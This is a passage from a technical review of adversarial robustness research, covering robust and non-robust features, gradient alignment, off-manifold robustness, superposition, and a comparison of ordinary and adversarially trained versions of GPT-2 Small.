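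Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, gave a general definition of robust and non-robust features and tested whether photographs contain both. They count any function f that turns a picture x into a number as a feature, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. With labels y of +1 and −1, a feature is useful if

**the average of y · f(x) is at least ρ, for some ρ > 0,**

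and robustly useful if

**the average of [ the minimum of y · f(x + δ) over every allowed δ ] is at least γ, for some γ > 0.**

A non-robust feature helps to predict the label, but not under attack. In the toy model, an attack lowers the strong feature's score from 0.9 to 0.6 and a weak feature's score from 0.15 to −0.15. Ordinary training rewards both types of feature because both help to predict the label when there is no attack.

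Nobody can list the features of a photograph, so Ilyas and colleagues used trained networks to separate them. To make a "robust" training set from CIFAR-10, they adversarially trained a ResNet-50 with an L2 bound of 0.5. For each training picture, they took a second one at random and adjusted its pixels over 1,000 steps until the robust network's last-layer activations nearly matched those for the first. They gave the result the first picture's label. Features that the robust network uses should predict this label, while any others should not, because they come from the randomly chosen picture. As a control, the researchers made another set the same way with an ordinary network.

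They then trained new networks on each set, without adversarial examples, and tested them on the original test pictures. The table shows the percentage of pictures the networks classified correctly.

| Training | No attack | L2 attack, ε = 0.25 | L2 attack, ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, original pictures | 95.25 | 4.49 | 0.0 |
| Adversarial, original pictures | 90.83 | 82.48 | 70.90 |
| Ordinary, "robust" set | 85.40 | 48.20 | 21.85 |
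| Ordinary, control set | 87.68 | 0.82 | 0.0 |

Changing only the training pictures made a network partly robust, which is strong evidence that the weakness of ordinary networks comes partly from the data. The control rules out the possibility that any pictures rebuilt from a network's activations would have this effect. Stronger attacks, with up to 2,500 steps, lowered the accuracy by no more than 2 percentage points. The new network was still far less robust than the adversarially trained one, partly because the rebuilt pictures it was trained on differ from real ones. At ε = 0.25, the new network correctly classified 62.49% of attacked test pictures that had been rebuilt in the same way, compared with about 48% of attacked real ones.

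The other experiment tested whether a network can learn to classify from non-robust features alone. Ilyas and colleagues chose a target class for each training picture and perturbed the picture, within an L2 distance of 0.5, until an ordinary network assigned it to that class. They then labeled the picture with the target class. To a person, the resulting set looks like ordinary photographs with the wrong labels. In one version they chose the target class at random (which occasionally picks the true class), and in the other they used a fixed rule, so every dog, for example, was labeled "frog".

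A network trained on the randomly labelled set classified 63.3% of normal test pictures correctly, and one trained on the fixed-rule set 43.7%, compared with 10% for guessing. On Restricted ImageNet the figures were 87.9% and 64.4%. The only dogs these networks had seen in training looked mislabelled, yet they often labelled real dogs correctly, so the tiny perturbations must have contained patterns that also occur in real pictures of the target class.

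The fixed rule gives the more convincing result. With random labels, the perturbation may add a little of the target's robust features. In a reply that Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge, Gabriel Goh found that a network can gain a little accuracy this way. With the fixed rule, the visible features consistently indicate the wrong answer, so a network that relied on them would call real dogs frogs. Only 16.2% of the network's answers followed the fixed rule. When the researchers used a robust network to create the perturbations, 65.5% of the answers followed it, and only 5.8% were correct.

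Non-robust features also help explain why an adversarial picture made for one network often fools another. Among five architectures, those that learned more from the fixed-rule set were also easier to fool with attacks designed for the original ResNet-50, presumably because they pick up the same non-robust features.

Not every adversarial example exploits a useful feature. Preetum Nakkiran constructed some that do not, and a network trained on them could not learn to classify real pictures. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls such cases "adversarial bugs", meaning blind spots of a particular set of weights. Ilyas and colleagues accept that both types can exist. Adversarial training presumably suppresses the bugs as well as the use of useful features, and it is unknown how much each effect contributes to the change in gradients.

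Critics also disagree about what non-robust features are. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) argues that if they were as useful as natural features, a network should be able to learn good representations from them alone. This challenges their general value more than their role in ordinary classifiers, which the mislabelled sets demonstrate directly. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) argues that many non-robust features are small parts of features that people recognise, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers. If so, part of what adversarial training does may be to make a network rely on the whole face instead of one easily altered detail, which would help explain why the gradients become recognisable. The definition of a robust feature can't explain this by itself, because it refers only to labels and perturbations, and a pattern can survive every small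 attack without meaning anything to a person.

### How the attacker's norm shapes the gradient

Ilyas and colleagues also worked out where the gradient points in a simple model with an L2-bounded attacker. The two classes are normal distributions with the same shape but different centres, μ and −μ. The classifier estimates the centres and the variances, and its gradient points along Σ⁻¹μ, where Σ is the matrix of variances. This divides the difference between the classes on each feature by that feature's variance, so a feature with little noise gets a large weight even if the classes barely differ on it.

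Suppose the class centres are (1, 0.2) and (−1, −0.2), and the two features have variances of 1 and 0.01. The ordinary gradient points along (1, 20), almost entirely towards the second feature. This feature is very predictive but fragile, because a shift of 0.4 moves it from one class's average to the other's. Robust training does not change the estimated centres, but it raises the estimated variances, proportionally most where they are smallest. For one strength of attack (λ = 4 in the researchers' formula), the variances become about 1.46 and 0.31. The gradient then points along (0.69, 0.66), and its angle to the line joining the two centres falls from 76 to 32 degrees.

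Ilyas and colleagues proved more generally that robust training can reduce the largest possible angle between the gradient and this line. In a classifier of photographs, the line would run from the average picture of one class to that of the other. The result helps explain why robust gradients follow large differences between classes. However, following the gradients of real robust networks produces details such as stripes and limbs, which are blurred out of an average picture and which a model with two round clouds cannot represent.

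An L∞ bound lets the attacker change every pixel by up to ε at once. If a score is a weighted sum of pixels, its gradient is the list of weights, and the attacker can change the score by up to ε times their L1 norm, the sum of their absolute values. Gradients of (3, 4) and (5, 0) both have an L2 length of 5, but their L1 norms are 7 and 5. Training against L∞ attacks should therefore favour sparse gradients like the second, which are zero or nearly zero for most pixels.

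Lunk, Garreau and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks*, extended this reasoning to networks with one hidden layer. They studied a training objective that is equivalent to adversarial training for certain loss functions and similar to it for others. They proved that as the training set and network grow without limit and ε shrinks to zero at a suitable rate, the trained networks approach a classifier with the lowest possible loss. If several classifiers achieve this loss, training selects one that minimises a combination of its complexity and the average size of its gradient, measured by the L1 norm for L∞ attacks. In experiments, adversarial training reduced the average L1 norm of the gradients and made the gradients sparser.

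A sparse gradient is easier to look at because it highlights a few regions instead of the whole picture. But the theorem covers only shallow networks and vanishing ε, and it does not predict which pixels remain. Sparsity also cannot fully explain recognisable gradients, since Engstrom et al., Santurkar et al. and Gaziv et al. all got recognisable pictures from networks trained with L2 bounds, which do not favour sparse gradients.

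### Distance to the decision boundary

The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which a classifier switches from one label to another. Etmann, Lunz and colleagues (2019), in *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability*, define the robustness of a classifier at a picture x as the distance ρ(x) from x to the nearest point with a different label. They compare it with the alignment between the picture and the gradient of its class score Ψ,

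**α(x) = |⟨x, ∇Ψ(x)⟩| / ‖∇Ψ(x)‖,**

where ⟨ , ⟩ multiplies two vectors entry by entry and adds up the products. Alignment equals the length of x times the absolute cosine similarity between x and the gradient, so it is largest when the gradient looks like the picture itself or its negative.

For a linear classifier with two classes and no constant term, ρ(x) and α(x) are equal. For example, a two-pixel picture (3, 4) has length 5. If the weights are (1, 0), the cosine similarity between the picture and the gradient is 0.6, and the nearest point on the boundary is 5 × 0.6 = 3 away. If the weights are (0.6, 0.8), the gradient points in the same direction as the picture, and the distance is 5, the largest possible. Making this classifier more robust at a given picture therefore makes its gradient look more like that picture.

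Deep networks are not linear, and the exact relationship breaks down for two main reasons. One is that the gradient changes from place to place, so Etmann and colleagues replace the true distance with an estimate, written ρ̃. They divide the score gap between the top class and a rival by the length of that gap's gradient, and take the smallest result over all rivals. The other is that networks contain constant terms, called biases, which affect the scores without multiplying any pixel. Write α† for the alignment with the gradient g of the score gap, and β for the contribution of the biases to that gap. The researchers proved that

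**ρ̃(x) ≤ α†(x) + |β| / ‖g‖.**

A large distance to the boundary requires high alignment if the bias term is small, but a network with a large bias term can be robust without being aligned. Without biases, most networks built from ReLU units, which replace negative numbers with zero, satisfy ρ̃ = α† exactly.

To test this on deep networks, Etmann and colleagues trained 16 networks on MNIST and fine-tuned several versions of ResNet-50 on ImageNet, penalising the length of the input gradient by different amounts. This penalty makes networks more robust without using adversarial examples in training. They then used three attacks to estimate how far 1,000 pictures were from each network's decision boundary. On ImageNet, the median alignment rose with the median robustness. On MNIST, it rose at first and then levelled off. Like Kaur and colleagues' results with randomised smoothing, these results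 suggest that the effect comes from robustness in general, not specifically from adversarial training.

Etmann and colleagues point out that alignment in this sense differs from being meaningful to a person. It depends on how the pixels represent the picture, so adding a constant to every pixel can change it. In MNIST, the black background has the value zero, so the gradient there adds nothing to the product, even when a missing stroke distinguishes two digits. The measure also compares a picture only with the gradient for its predicted class, so it can explain why the outline of a dog appears in the gradient for "dog", but not why following the gradient for "bird" adds a beak.

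### Off-manifold robustness

Most combinations of pixel values look like static. Natural pictures are thought to lie near a thin curved surface, or manifold, within the space of all possible pictures. Some changes to a picture, such as turning a dog's head, move it along the surface and keep it natural. Others, such as adding grain, move it off the surface. Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023) propose in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* that gradients look meaningful when a model is much less sensitive to changes off the surface than to changes along it.

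Write Pₓ for the projection that keeps only the part of a vector running along the surface at x. A small random change u then splits into an on-manifold part, Pₓu, and an off-manifold part, u_off = u − Pₓu. A model f is off-manifold robust to degree ρ₁ if

**average of (f(x + u_off) − f(x))² / average of (f(x + u) − f(x))² ≤ ρ₁,**

and its gradient is aligned with the manifold to degree ρ₂ if

**‖∇f(x) − Pₓ∇f(x)‖² / ‖∇f(x)‖² ≤ ρ₂.**

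Srinivas and colleagues proved that these two fractions become equal as the random changes shrink towards zero. This is because a tiny change u alters the output by about ∇f · u. If u is random noise with variance σ², the average squared change in the output is σ² times the gradient's squared length. For the off-manifold part of u, it is σ² times the squared length of the gradient's off-manifold part. For example, if the surface is horizontal and the gradient is (3, 1), both fractions are 1/10.

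The theorem is close to a restatement, since a gradient measures sensitivity. It does not explain why robust training should reduce sensitivity particularly off the surface, when the attacker in adversarial training may move in any direction. Srinivas and colleagues argue that a classifier has to respond to some changes along the surface to tell dogs from cats, so robustness in those directions conflicts with accuracy. There is no such conflict off the surface, because there is no training data there, so training can remove that sensitivity with little loss of accuracy. They acknowledge that this is not a rigorous proof.

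They also argue that the relevant surface includes only the parts of a picture that help determine its class. If cats and dogs appear equally often against every background, the background carries no information about the label. In an ideal classifier, which knows the true probability of every picture in each class, the background's contributions to the gradient cancel out exactly. They then hypothesise that people find a gradient meaningful exactly when it highlights only the informative parts. This may not apply to datasets with many varied classes, where the background is often informative and an ideal classifier could respond to blue sky as well as to horses.

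To test the theory, Srinivas and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 using adversarial training, randomised smoothing or a penalty on the length of the gradient. They estimated the surface with an autoencoder, a network that in this case compressed each picture into 128 numbers and reconstructed the picture from them. They perturbed pictures along the estimated surface or away from it, and measured how much each network's output changed.

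The researchers also needed to measure perceptual alignment without having people look at thousands of gradients. A diffusion model can estimate which change to a picture's pixels would make the picture more probable. The researchers used this change as a stand-in for an ideal classifier's gradient and compared it with each network's gradient using LPIPS, an existing measure of how similar two pictures look to people.

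The results fell into three regimes:

- **Weak robustness.** With little robust training, the networks were accurate but more sensitive to changes off the surface than along it, and their gradients looked like noise.
- **Bayes-aligned robustness.** With more robust training, sensitivity off the surface fell while sensitivity along it stayed about the same. The networks remained accurate, and their gradients were most similar to the diffusion model's.
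- **Excessive robustness.** With still more, the networks also became insensitive to changes along the surface. Accuracy fell sharply and the gradients became less similar to the diffusion model's.

The pattern was the same for all three training methods, and alignment also rose and then fell on a smaller version of ImageNet (64 by 64 pixels). This fits Gaziv and colleagues' finding that raising the training bound from 3 to 10 did not clearly improve the match with people. In a further test, the researchers added the letter "A" to handwritten digits as a distraction. An ordinary network was already less sensitive to noise on the letter than on the digit, and adversarial training made this difference much larger.

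This account goes further than the others towards explaining why robust gradients add realistic features, since changes along the surface are by definition those that keep a picture natural. But the evidence depends on how well the autoencoder and the diffusion model represent natural pictures. An autoencoder that reduces 3,072 pixel values to 128 numbers loses fine detail, so some of what the experiment counts as "off-manifold" may be natural detail that the autoencoder lost. The theorem also describes only very small changes to a picture, so it cannot explain Reznik and colleagues' finding that robust classifiers and people often disagree about unusual pictures.

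### Do aligned gradients make a classifier robust?

If recognisable gradients are more than a side effect of robustness, training a network to have them might make it robust. Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2023), in *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?*, tested this without showing the network any perturbed pictures. They added a second term to the ordinary classification loss, so that training

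**minimises L(x, y) + λ · [ the sum over all classes c of 1 − cos(∇f_c(x), g(x, c)) ].**

Here f_c is the network's score for class c, and g(x, c) is a target direction that should make picture x look more like class c. The cosine ignores the length of the gradient, which matters because earlier work had shown that shorter gradients make a network more robust.

Since nobody knows the correct target directions, the researchers tried four types. Three point from the picture x towards another picture: an arbitrary training picture of class c, the average of all training pictures in class c, or the picture closest to x among a sample from class c. The fourth comes from diffusion models. It takes the direction that makes a noisy version of x more probable as a member of class c and subtracts the direction that makes it more probable in general. The result is the direction that makes class c more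 probable given the noisy picture.

The table shows the percentage of CIFAR-10 test images that each network classified correctly, without an attack and under AutoAttack. The attack bounds are 0.5 for L2 and 8/255 for L∞. ViT is a vision transformer, an image classifier with an architecture similar to a language model's.

| Training | ResNet-18, no attack | ResNet-18, L2 | ResNet-18, L∞ | ViT, no attack | ViT, L2 | ViT, L∞ |
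|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.61 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 80.51 | 0.87 | 0.01 |
| Target: one picture | 79.46 | 46.63 | 13.50 | 78.06 | 15.47 | 0.21 |
| Target: class average | 81.41 | 47.25 | 11.24 | 78.98 | 13.73 | 0.17 |
| Target: nearest picture | 80.65 | 42.12 | 7.51 | 79.00 | 13.91 | 0.15 |
| Target: diffusion model | 78.56 | 55.39 | 23.97 | 85.75 | 61.02 | 22.1 |
| Adversarial, L2 | 86.79 | 60.82 | 19.63 | 72.81 | 42.99 | 8.13 |
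| Adversarial, L∞ | 82.49 | 56.57 | 37.59 | 62.20 | 42.80 | 24.62 |

All four targets made the ResNet much more robust, and the diffusion targets came close to adversarial training against L2 attacks. On STL, a dataset with only 5,000 training pictures, networks trained on diffusion targets classified 65.96% of pictures correctly under an L2 attack, compared with about 46% after adversarial training. The ResNet trained on diffusion targets was also more accurate under an attack stronger than the one used in adversarial training. It scored 30.43% at an L2 bound of 1, compared with 18.81% for the ResNet adversarially trained with a bound of 0.5.

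Ganz and colleagues also found that increasing λ made the gradients look more meaningful and the networks more robust. Adding the gradient term to adversarial training with an L2 bound raised accuracy from 60.82% to 61.73% under L2 attacks and from 19.63% to 23.52% under L∞ attacks. So aligned gradients seem to add some robustness beyond what adversarial training provides.

One objection is that the targets may themselves introduce robustness. Ganz and colleagues anticipated part of this and rejected as circular an earlier method that made networks robust by training them to copy a robust network's gradients. Their diffusion models had no adversarial training, but they had learned to remove noise, and the targets derived from them are in effect gradients of a classifier for noisy pictures. Randomised smoothing shows that classifying noisy pictures well can make a network robust, so the diffusion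 targets may teach robustness indirectly.

The three simpler targets avoid this problem because they come directly from the training pictures. They still gave the ResNet 42% to 47% accuracy under L2 attacks, so the objection cannot explain the whole effect. But these targets may add robustness in another way. If a class score always rises in the direction of one fixed picture, the classifier roughly measures the distance to that picture. Such a classifier depends on large differences spread over many pixels, which a small perturbation cannot reverse. One arbitrary picture per class worked about as well as the class average, which suggests that consistent, large-scale targets may matter more than how meaningful they look. Training on equally consistent targets that no person would recognise could distinguish between the two explanations.

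Aligned gradients also do not guarantee much robustness. The simpler targets made the vision transformer's gradients look more meaningful, but the model classified almost no pictures correctly under L∞ attacks. Feather and colleagues compared two equally robust versions of AlexNet and found that one had far more recognisable metamers than the other. Robustness and human-like representations tend to increase together, but neither seems to determine the other.

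## Does adversarial training simplify features, in language models too?

Adversarial training often leaves a network with fewer features and less overlap between them, which may help explain why robust image classifiers are easier to interpret. The evidence is clearest in toy models, and some image classifiers gain features instead. In what seems to be the first matched comparison on a language model, a robust version of GPT-2 Small used fewer features for a simple task than an ordinary version did. Nobody has shown that the remaining features are easier for people to understand, and researchers have not agreed on a counterpart in text to the perceptually aligned gradients of image classifiers.

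### How overlapping features help an attacker

Suppose a layer uses superposition to store three features in two dimensions, as arrows 120 degrees apart:

**v₁ = (1, 0), v₂ = (−0.5, 0.87), v₃ = (−0.5, −0.87).**

The activation is the sum of these arrows, each multiplied by the strength of its feature. To read off a feature's strength, the network multiplies the activation and the feature's arrow entry by entry and adds up the products. If only feature 1 is present, at strength 1, the activation is (1, 0). The reading is then 1 for feature 1 and −0.5 for each of the other two. The network can replace negative readings with zero, which recovers all three strengths exactly.

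This stops working when several features are present at once. With features 1 and 2 both at strength 1, the activation is (0.5, 0.87) and both readings are only 0.5. Researchers call this interference. It does little harm on average if the features rarely occur together, so superposition can let a network store many more features.

But an attacker can create combinations that rarely occur naturally. Adding 0.3 of features 2 and 3 to an input that contains feature 1 lowers the reading for feature 1 from 1 to 0.7, even though feature 1 has not changed. If each feature had its own dimension, the reading would stay at 1. The effect grows with the number of overlaps. If a feature overlaps by 0.05 with each of 400 others, raising all 400 by 0.05 shifts the feature's reading by 0.05 × 0.05 × 400 = 1, as much as adding the feature at full strength. Goodfellow and colleagues described small effects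 adding up across pixels in the same way.

Gorton and Lewis (2025) argue in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* that interference may be the main cause of adversarial examples. This would explain why the perturbations look like noise, since the attacker alters many unrelated features that happen to overlap with the target. It would also explain why robustness reduces accuracy, because a network that gives up superposition can store less. Errors can also build up across layers, as false readings in one layer become input to the next.

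### Do attacks exploit the overlap?

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, tested whether real attacks follow the pattern that interference predicts. They built small linear networks that compress the evidence for many classes into a few dimensions and then pick the class with the most evidence. In such a network, the best L2 perturbation δ for turning class a into class b is proportional to

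**Wᵀ(w_b − w_a),**

where W is the matrix that maps the input to the narrow layer, and w_a and w_b are the directions along which the network reads the two classes. The attacker therefore changes each input according to how much its direction overlaps with the difference between the two classes, even if that input is evidence for a third class.

PGD finds perturbations without using this formula, but they pointed in nearly the same directions as the formula's. The average cosine similarity was 0.97 for six classes in two dimensions and 0.92 for 90 classes in 30 dimensions, compared with about 0 for random directions. When the layer had as many dimensions as classes, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples, because any change that altered the network's answer also altered the correct answer.

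The same account may explain why an attack made for one network often fools another. 98% of attacks transferred between networks when the training data led them to arrange their classes in almost the same way, but only 5% did when the data allowed different arrangements.

Stevinson and colleagues then trained vision transformers on photographs, with a narrow layer just before the class scores. When an attack made a model classify a truck as a car, for example, it also lowered the score for "horse" and raised the score for "ship". On CIFAR-10, the overlaps between the class directions predicted these side effects well when the narrow layer had two dimensions (a correlation of 0.89), but poorly when it had ten (0.16). Attacks still succeeded with ten dimensions, so overlap between class directions cannot be the only weakness.

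A network can also develop a bottleneck without having a narrow layer. As the researchers strengthened weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights, the number of dimensions needed to capture 95% of the variation in a transformer's activations fell from 29 to 6, and the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79. Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is enough to make a network vulnerable but not necessary, and they leave the effect of adversarial training to future work.

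### Which features does robust training remove?

Gorton and Lewis studied adversarial training, starting with a toy model that Elhage and colleagues introduced in 2022. The network compresses 100 features into 20 dimensions and tries to reconstruct them. The rarer the features are in the data, the more of them the network stores. Across 30 such networks, those with more superposition were generally more vulnerable. The main exception was that vulnerability dipped where the networks stored features in pairs pointing in opposite directions.

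The researchers then trained new networks on an equal mix of ordinary and attacked inputs, with perturbations 10% as long as the input. These networks stored fewer features per dimension than ordinary networks trained on equally rare features. In the pair they examined most closely, features overlapped about twice as much on average in the ordinary network as in the robust one. The robust networks also resisted attacks better than their amount of superposition would predict, so the arrangement of the overlaps probably matters as well as the total.

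Nobody can count the true features of a real image classifier, so Gorton and Lewis used sparse autoencoders as an indirect measure. They trained the autoencoders on the activations of ResNet-18 networks published by Salman and colleagues, which had been trained on ImageNet with L2 bounds of 0, 1, 3 and 5. With the same number of active features, the autoencoders reconstructed the activations of more robust networks more accurately. Gorton and Lewis interpret this as a sign of less superposition and say they have no other hypothesis for it. Another plausible explanation is that robust networks' activations contain less information to reconstruct, since these networks ignore fine detail and are less accurate.

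They also counted how many autoencoder features were active for attacked pictures. In the last stage of the network, PGD raised the average number of active features from 126 to 351. We would expect this increase if attacks work by activating many overlapping features, but attacked pictures also produce unusual activations, which an autoencoder may need more features to describe.

Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, used the same toy model to find out which features adversarial training removes. Elimadi made 30 of the 100 features strong by multiplying their values by 6, and the other 70 weak by multiplying theirs by 0.2. The weak features stood in for the non-robust features that Ilyas and colleagues found in photographs. At all four levels of sparsity tested, the adversarially trained network dropped all 70 weak features and kept all 30 strong ones. At the two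 highest levels of sparsity, the ordinary network kept all 100. This suggests that adversarial training reduces superposition because the network stops storing features that an attacker can easily disrupt, and so has fewer features to fit into the same space.

The result is so clean partly because Elimadi chose the two strengths by hand. At the highest sparsity, the attack had a size of roughly 0.9, which was much larger than a weak feature's value when present (about 0.19) but much smaller than a strong feature's (about 5.7). The network also only had to reconstruct its inputs, so dropping a weak feature added little to its error, whereas a non-robust feature in a photograph can be very useful for predicting the label. The experiment shows that the proposed mechanism can work, but not how much of the change in real classifiers it explains.

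### When robust training adds features

Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, found that adversarial training can also increase the number of features. They trained a sparse autoencoder on a layer's activations and calculated each feature's share pᵢ of the total activation. The "effective" number of features is then

**F = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ).**

Four features with equal shares of the activation give F = 4. If one accounts for 70% and the others for 10% each, F is about 2.6. Dividing F by the number of neurons in the layer gives a measure of superposition. In toy models with known features, this measure had a correlation of 0.94 with reference values calculated directly from the weights.

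The effect of adversarial training depended on the difficulty of the task and the capacity of the network. In networks that separated two classes of small images, such as handwritten digits, F rose to as much as twice its original value. With ten classes, it fell by up to 60%. Single-layer networks with 8 units lost features on every task, while those with 512 units gained features even with ten classes. Bereska and colleagues suggest that a network with spare capacity can add features that help it resist attacks, while a network without it has to drop some.

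Different layers of the same network can also change in opposite directions. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, the early layers lost up to half their effective features while the late layers gained up to four times as many. The late-layer gain disappeared when the researchers reduced the network to a quarter of its width. They suggest that early layers handle fine detail that an attacker can easily change, while late layers handle more meaningful patterns, but they did not test this explanation.

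These findings conflict less with those of Gorton and Lewis than they seem to. The CIFAR-10 networks had to separate only ten classes, compared with 1,000 for the ImageNet networks, so they probably had more spare capacity. The studies also used different measures, and an autoencoder might reconstruct each robust activation more accurately even if the network uses a wider variety of features across all pictures.

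Some results don't fit the capacity explanation. With three classes, for example, mild adversarial training often added features and stronger training removed them, which Bereska and colleagues cannot explain. The feature counts also depend on how the autoencoder is set up, so they can only be used to compare networks analysed in the same way.

The study did not measure whether the networks that gained features also became easier to interpret. If they did, having fewer features could not be the general reason robust networks are more interpretable. Adversarial training might instead replace patterns people cannot recognise with a larger number of recognisable ones.

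A small language model is probably closer to the crowded case, since it has to predict all kinds of text using only a few hundred dimensions. Adversarial training should then reduce the number of features it represents.

### A matched comparison in GPT-2 Small

In *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way*, Elimadi (2026) tested this on GPT-2 Small, an early language model with 124 million weights. Elimadi further trained one ordinary and six robust versions from the same published weights, on the same one billion tokens of web text in the same order. The ordinary version was trained only to predict the next token. For the robust versions, a ten-step PGD attack also perturbed the token embeddings to make these predictions worse. The safety training of Xhonneux and colleagues uses similar perturbations, but to elicit harmful answers.

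The robust versions differed in the perturbation bound ε, which was 5%, 7.5% or 10% of the average length of an embedding, and in the weight of the attacked text, which was 20% or 50% of the training loss. The main comparison used the most robust version, with a bound of 10% and a weight of 50%. Under attack, the loss rose by 1.642 nats (the unit for loss calculated with natural logarithms) in the ordinary version and by 0.362 nats in the robust one. On geometric average, the attack divided the probability of the correct token by about 5.2 in the ordinary version and 1.4 in the robust one.

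For a fair comparison of their inner workings, two models should both be able to do the task being studied. Elimadi used indirect object identification, in which the model completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with the right name. The ordinary version ranked the right name above the wrong one in 99.6% of the prompts, and the robust version did so in 99.4%. An earlier ordinary model trained from scratch had reached only 55.4%, so the experiment started from a model that could already do the task.

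Elimadi trained sparse autoencoders on the residual stream two thirds of the way through the model. Each had a dictionary of 12,288 features and used 32 per token on average. The reconstruction error was 1.1601 for the ordinary version of the model and 1.1293 for the robust one, which is 2.65% lower. The difference is small, but much larger than the variation between autoencoders trained from different random starting points.

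The number of features involved in the task changed more. At the positions of the names and the end of the sentence, 1,612 features were active in the ordinary version and 1,196 in the robust one, a fall of 26%. Elimadi also estimated how much each feature contributed to the preference for the right name. In the ordinary version, 343 features accounted for 90% of the total contribution, compared with 276 in the robust one. These were similar shares of the active features (21% and 23%), so the robust version used fewer features but did not rely more heavily on a few of them.

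The table shows all seven versions. The errors and feature counts are averages over three autoencoders. The errors come from a slightly different way of running the autoencoders, so they differ a little from the figures above. The last column gives the score on a second task, described below.

| Bound ε | Weight on attacked text | Rise in loss under attack (nats) | Autoencoder error | Active features, name task | Score, year task |
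|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | – | 1.642 | 1.1528 | 1,601 | 0.671 |
| 5% | 20% | 0.655 | 1.1315 | 1,483 | 0.609 |
| 7.5% | 20% | 0.556 | 1.1277 | 1,408 | 0.584 |
| 10% | 20% | 0.495 | 1.1242 | 1,371 | 0.554 |
| 5% | 50% | 0.494 | 1.1432 | 1,370 | 0.559 |
| 7.5% | 50% | 0.413 | 1.1301 | 1,266 | 0.500 |
| 10% | 50% | 0.362 | 1.1260 | 1,182 | 0.442 |

The number of active features falls steadily as the model becomes more robust. Every robust version has a lower autoencoder error than the ordinary one, but the error does not keep falling with robustness, since the version with the lowest error is the fourth most robust. The feature counts are therefore better evidence that stronger adversarial training simplifies the model's representations further.

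Elimadi also measured, without using an autoencoder, how quickly the variation in the activations falls off from the direction with the most variation to the direction with the least. It fell off faster in the more robust versions, so their activations are concentrated in fewer directions. This supports the claim that the representations are simpler, but does not by itself show that features overlap less. Stevinson and colleagues found that compressing activations into fewer dimensions increased interference in image classifiers. Overlap falls only if the model loses features faster than it loses usable dimensions, and Elimadi's experiment did not measure this directly.

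### Are the circuits smaller too?

A model with fewer active features could still combine them in a complicated way, so Elimadi also measured the size of the circuit behind the name task. The study treats GPT-2 Small as a graph with 156 parts and 32,491 connections, or edges, between them. The parts are 144 attention heads, which move information between tokens, and 12 MLP blocks, which process each token separately.

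A gradient-based method first estimates how much each edge matters to the task. The program then keeps the top k edges as they are, and gives every other edge the value it would have if the two names in the prompt were swapped. Write Y for the model's preference for the right name over the wrong one. The faithfulness of the circuit is

**F(k) = [Y(circuit) − Y(swapped)] / [Y(full model) − Y(swapped)].**

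For example, suppose the preference is 4 in the full model and −4 when the names are swapped. A circuit with a preference of 3.2 then has a faithfulness of (3.2 + 4) / (4 + 4) = 90%. The full model always scores 100%, and a circuit that keeps no edges scores 0%.

The table shows the faithfulness for different numbers of edges in the two main versions.

| Edges kept | Ordinary | Robust |
|---|---|---|
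| 256 | 0.32 | 0.20 |
| 512 | 0.73 | 0.61 |
| 1,000 | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| 2,000 | 0.89 | 0.97 |
| 4,000 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| 8,000 | 0.91 | 0.98 |
| 16,000 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| 32,491 (all) | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Both versions first reach 85% faithfulness at 1,000 edges. The robust version also reaches 90% at 1,000 edges, while the ordinary one needs 4,000. To reach 95%, the robust version needs 2,000 edges and the ordinary one needs 16,000. At 70%, the ordinary version has the smaller circuit, with 512 edges against 1,000, though Elimadi does not count anything below 85% as a faithful circuit. So adversarial training seems to have made little difference to the core of the computation, but the ordinary version needs many more minor connections to reproduce the behaviour almost completely.

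The gap at 90% faithfulness overstates the difference between the two versions. The ordinary version's faithfulness barely changes between 1,000 and 8,000 edges and is already 89% at 2,000, so a difference of one or two percentage points determines when it reaches 90%. The gap at 95% is more convincing, because the ordinary version is still at 91% with 8,000 edges. But the measurements are noisy, as the robust version's faithfulness falls from 97% to 92% when its circuit grows from 2,000 to 4,000 edges.

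All six robust versions gave similar results, needing 1,000 or 2,000 edges to reach 90% and 2,000 to reach 95%. With FineWeb, a different collection of web text, the ordinary version needed 4,000 edges to reach 90% and 8,000 to reach 95%, while the robust one needed 1,000 and 2,000. But the six robust versions were all compared with the same ordinary version, and FineWeb adds only one more control. Elimadi did not measure how much circuit size varies between repeated runs of ordinary training or between different sets of prompts. If it varies a lot, part of the gap could be due to chance.

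The evidence also comes mainly from one task. In a second task, the model has to complete a phrase such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year. The score, which is the total probability of later years minus that of the same and earlier ones, fell from 0.671 in the ordinary version to 0.442 in the most robust one. The robust version again had fewer active features (360 against 563) and a smaller circuit at 95% faithfulness (2,000 edges against 8,000), but these differences may partly reflect a weaker ability to do the task. A weaker ability could also partly explain the results on the name task, because both versions are so close to 100% accuracy that a modest decline might not show.

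GPT-2 Small is also tiny compared with current chatbots, and Elimadi trained autoencoders at only one point in the model. The robustness tests used perturbed embeddings, as in training, rather than attacks made of real text. Elimadi also did not examine what the remaining features represent.

### What would an aligned gradient look like in text?

People can judge an image classifier's gradients by eye. In 2023, Srinivas and colleagues compared such gradients with a diffusion model's estimates, which they believed was the first quantitative comparison of its kind. For text, it is harder to say what the gradient should look like.

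The input gradient of a language model gives one vector for each token's embedding. The vector's length measures how sensitive the output is to that token, and its direction is the one in which changing the embedding would affect the output most. Researchers can check whether the tokens with the longest vectors are the words that people consider important. The direction is closer to what makes image gradients striking, since it should show, for example, how to turn a negative review into a positive one, but it usually doesn't point to the embedding of any actual word.

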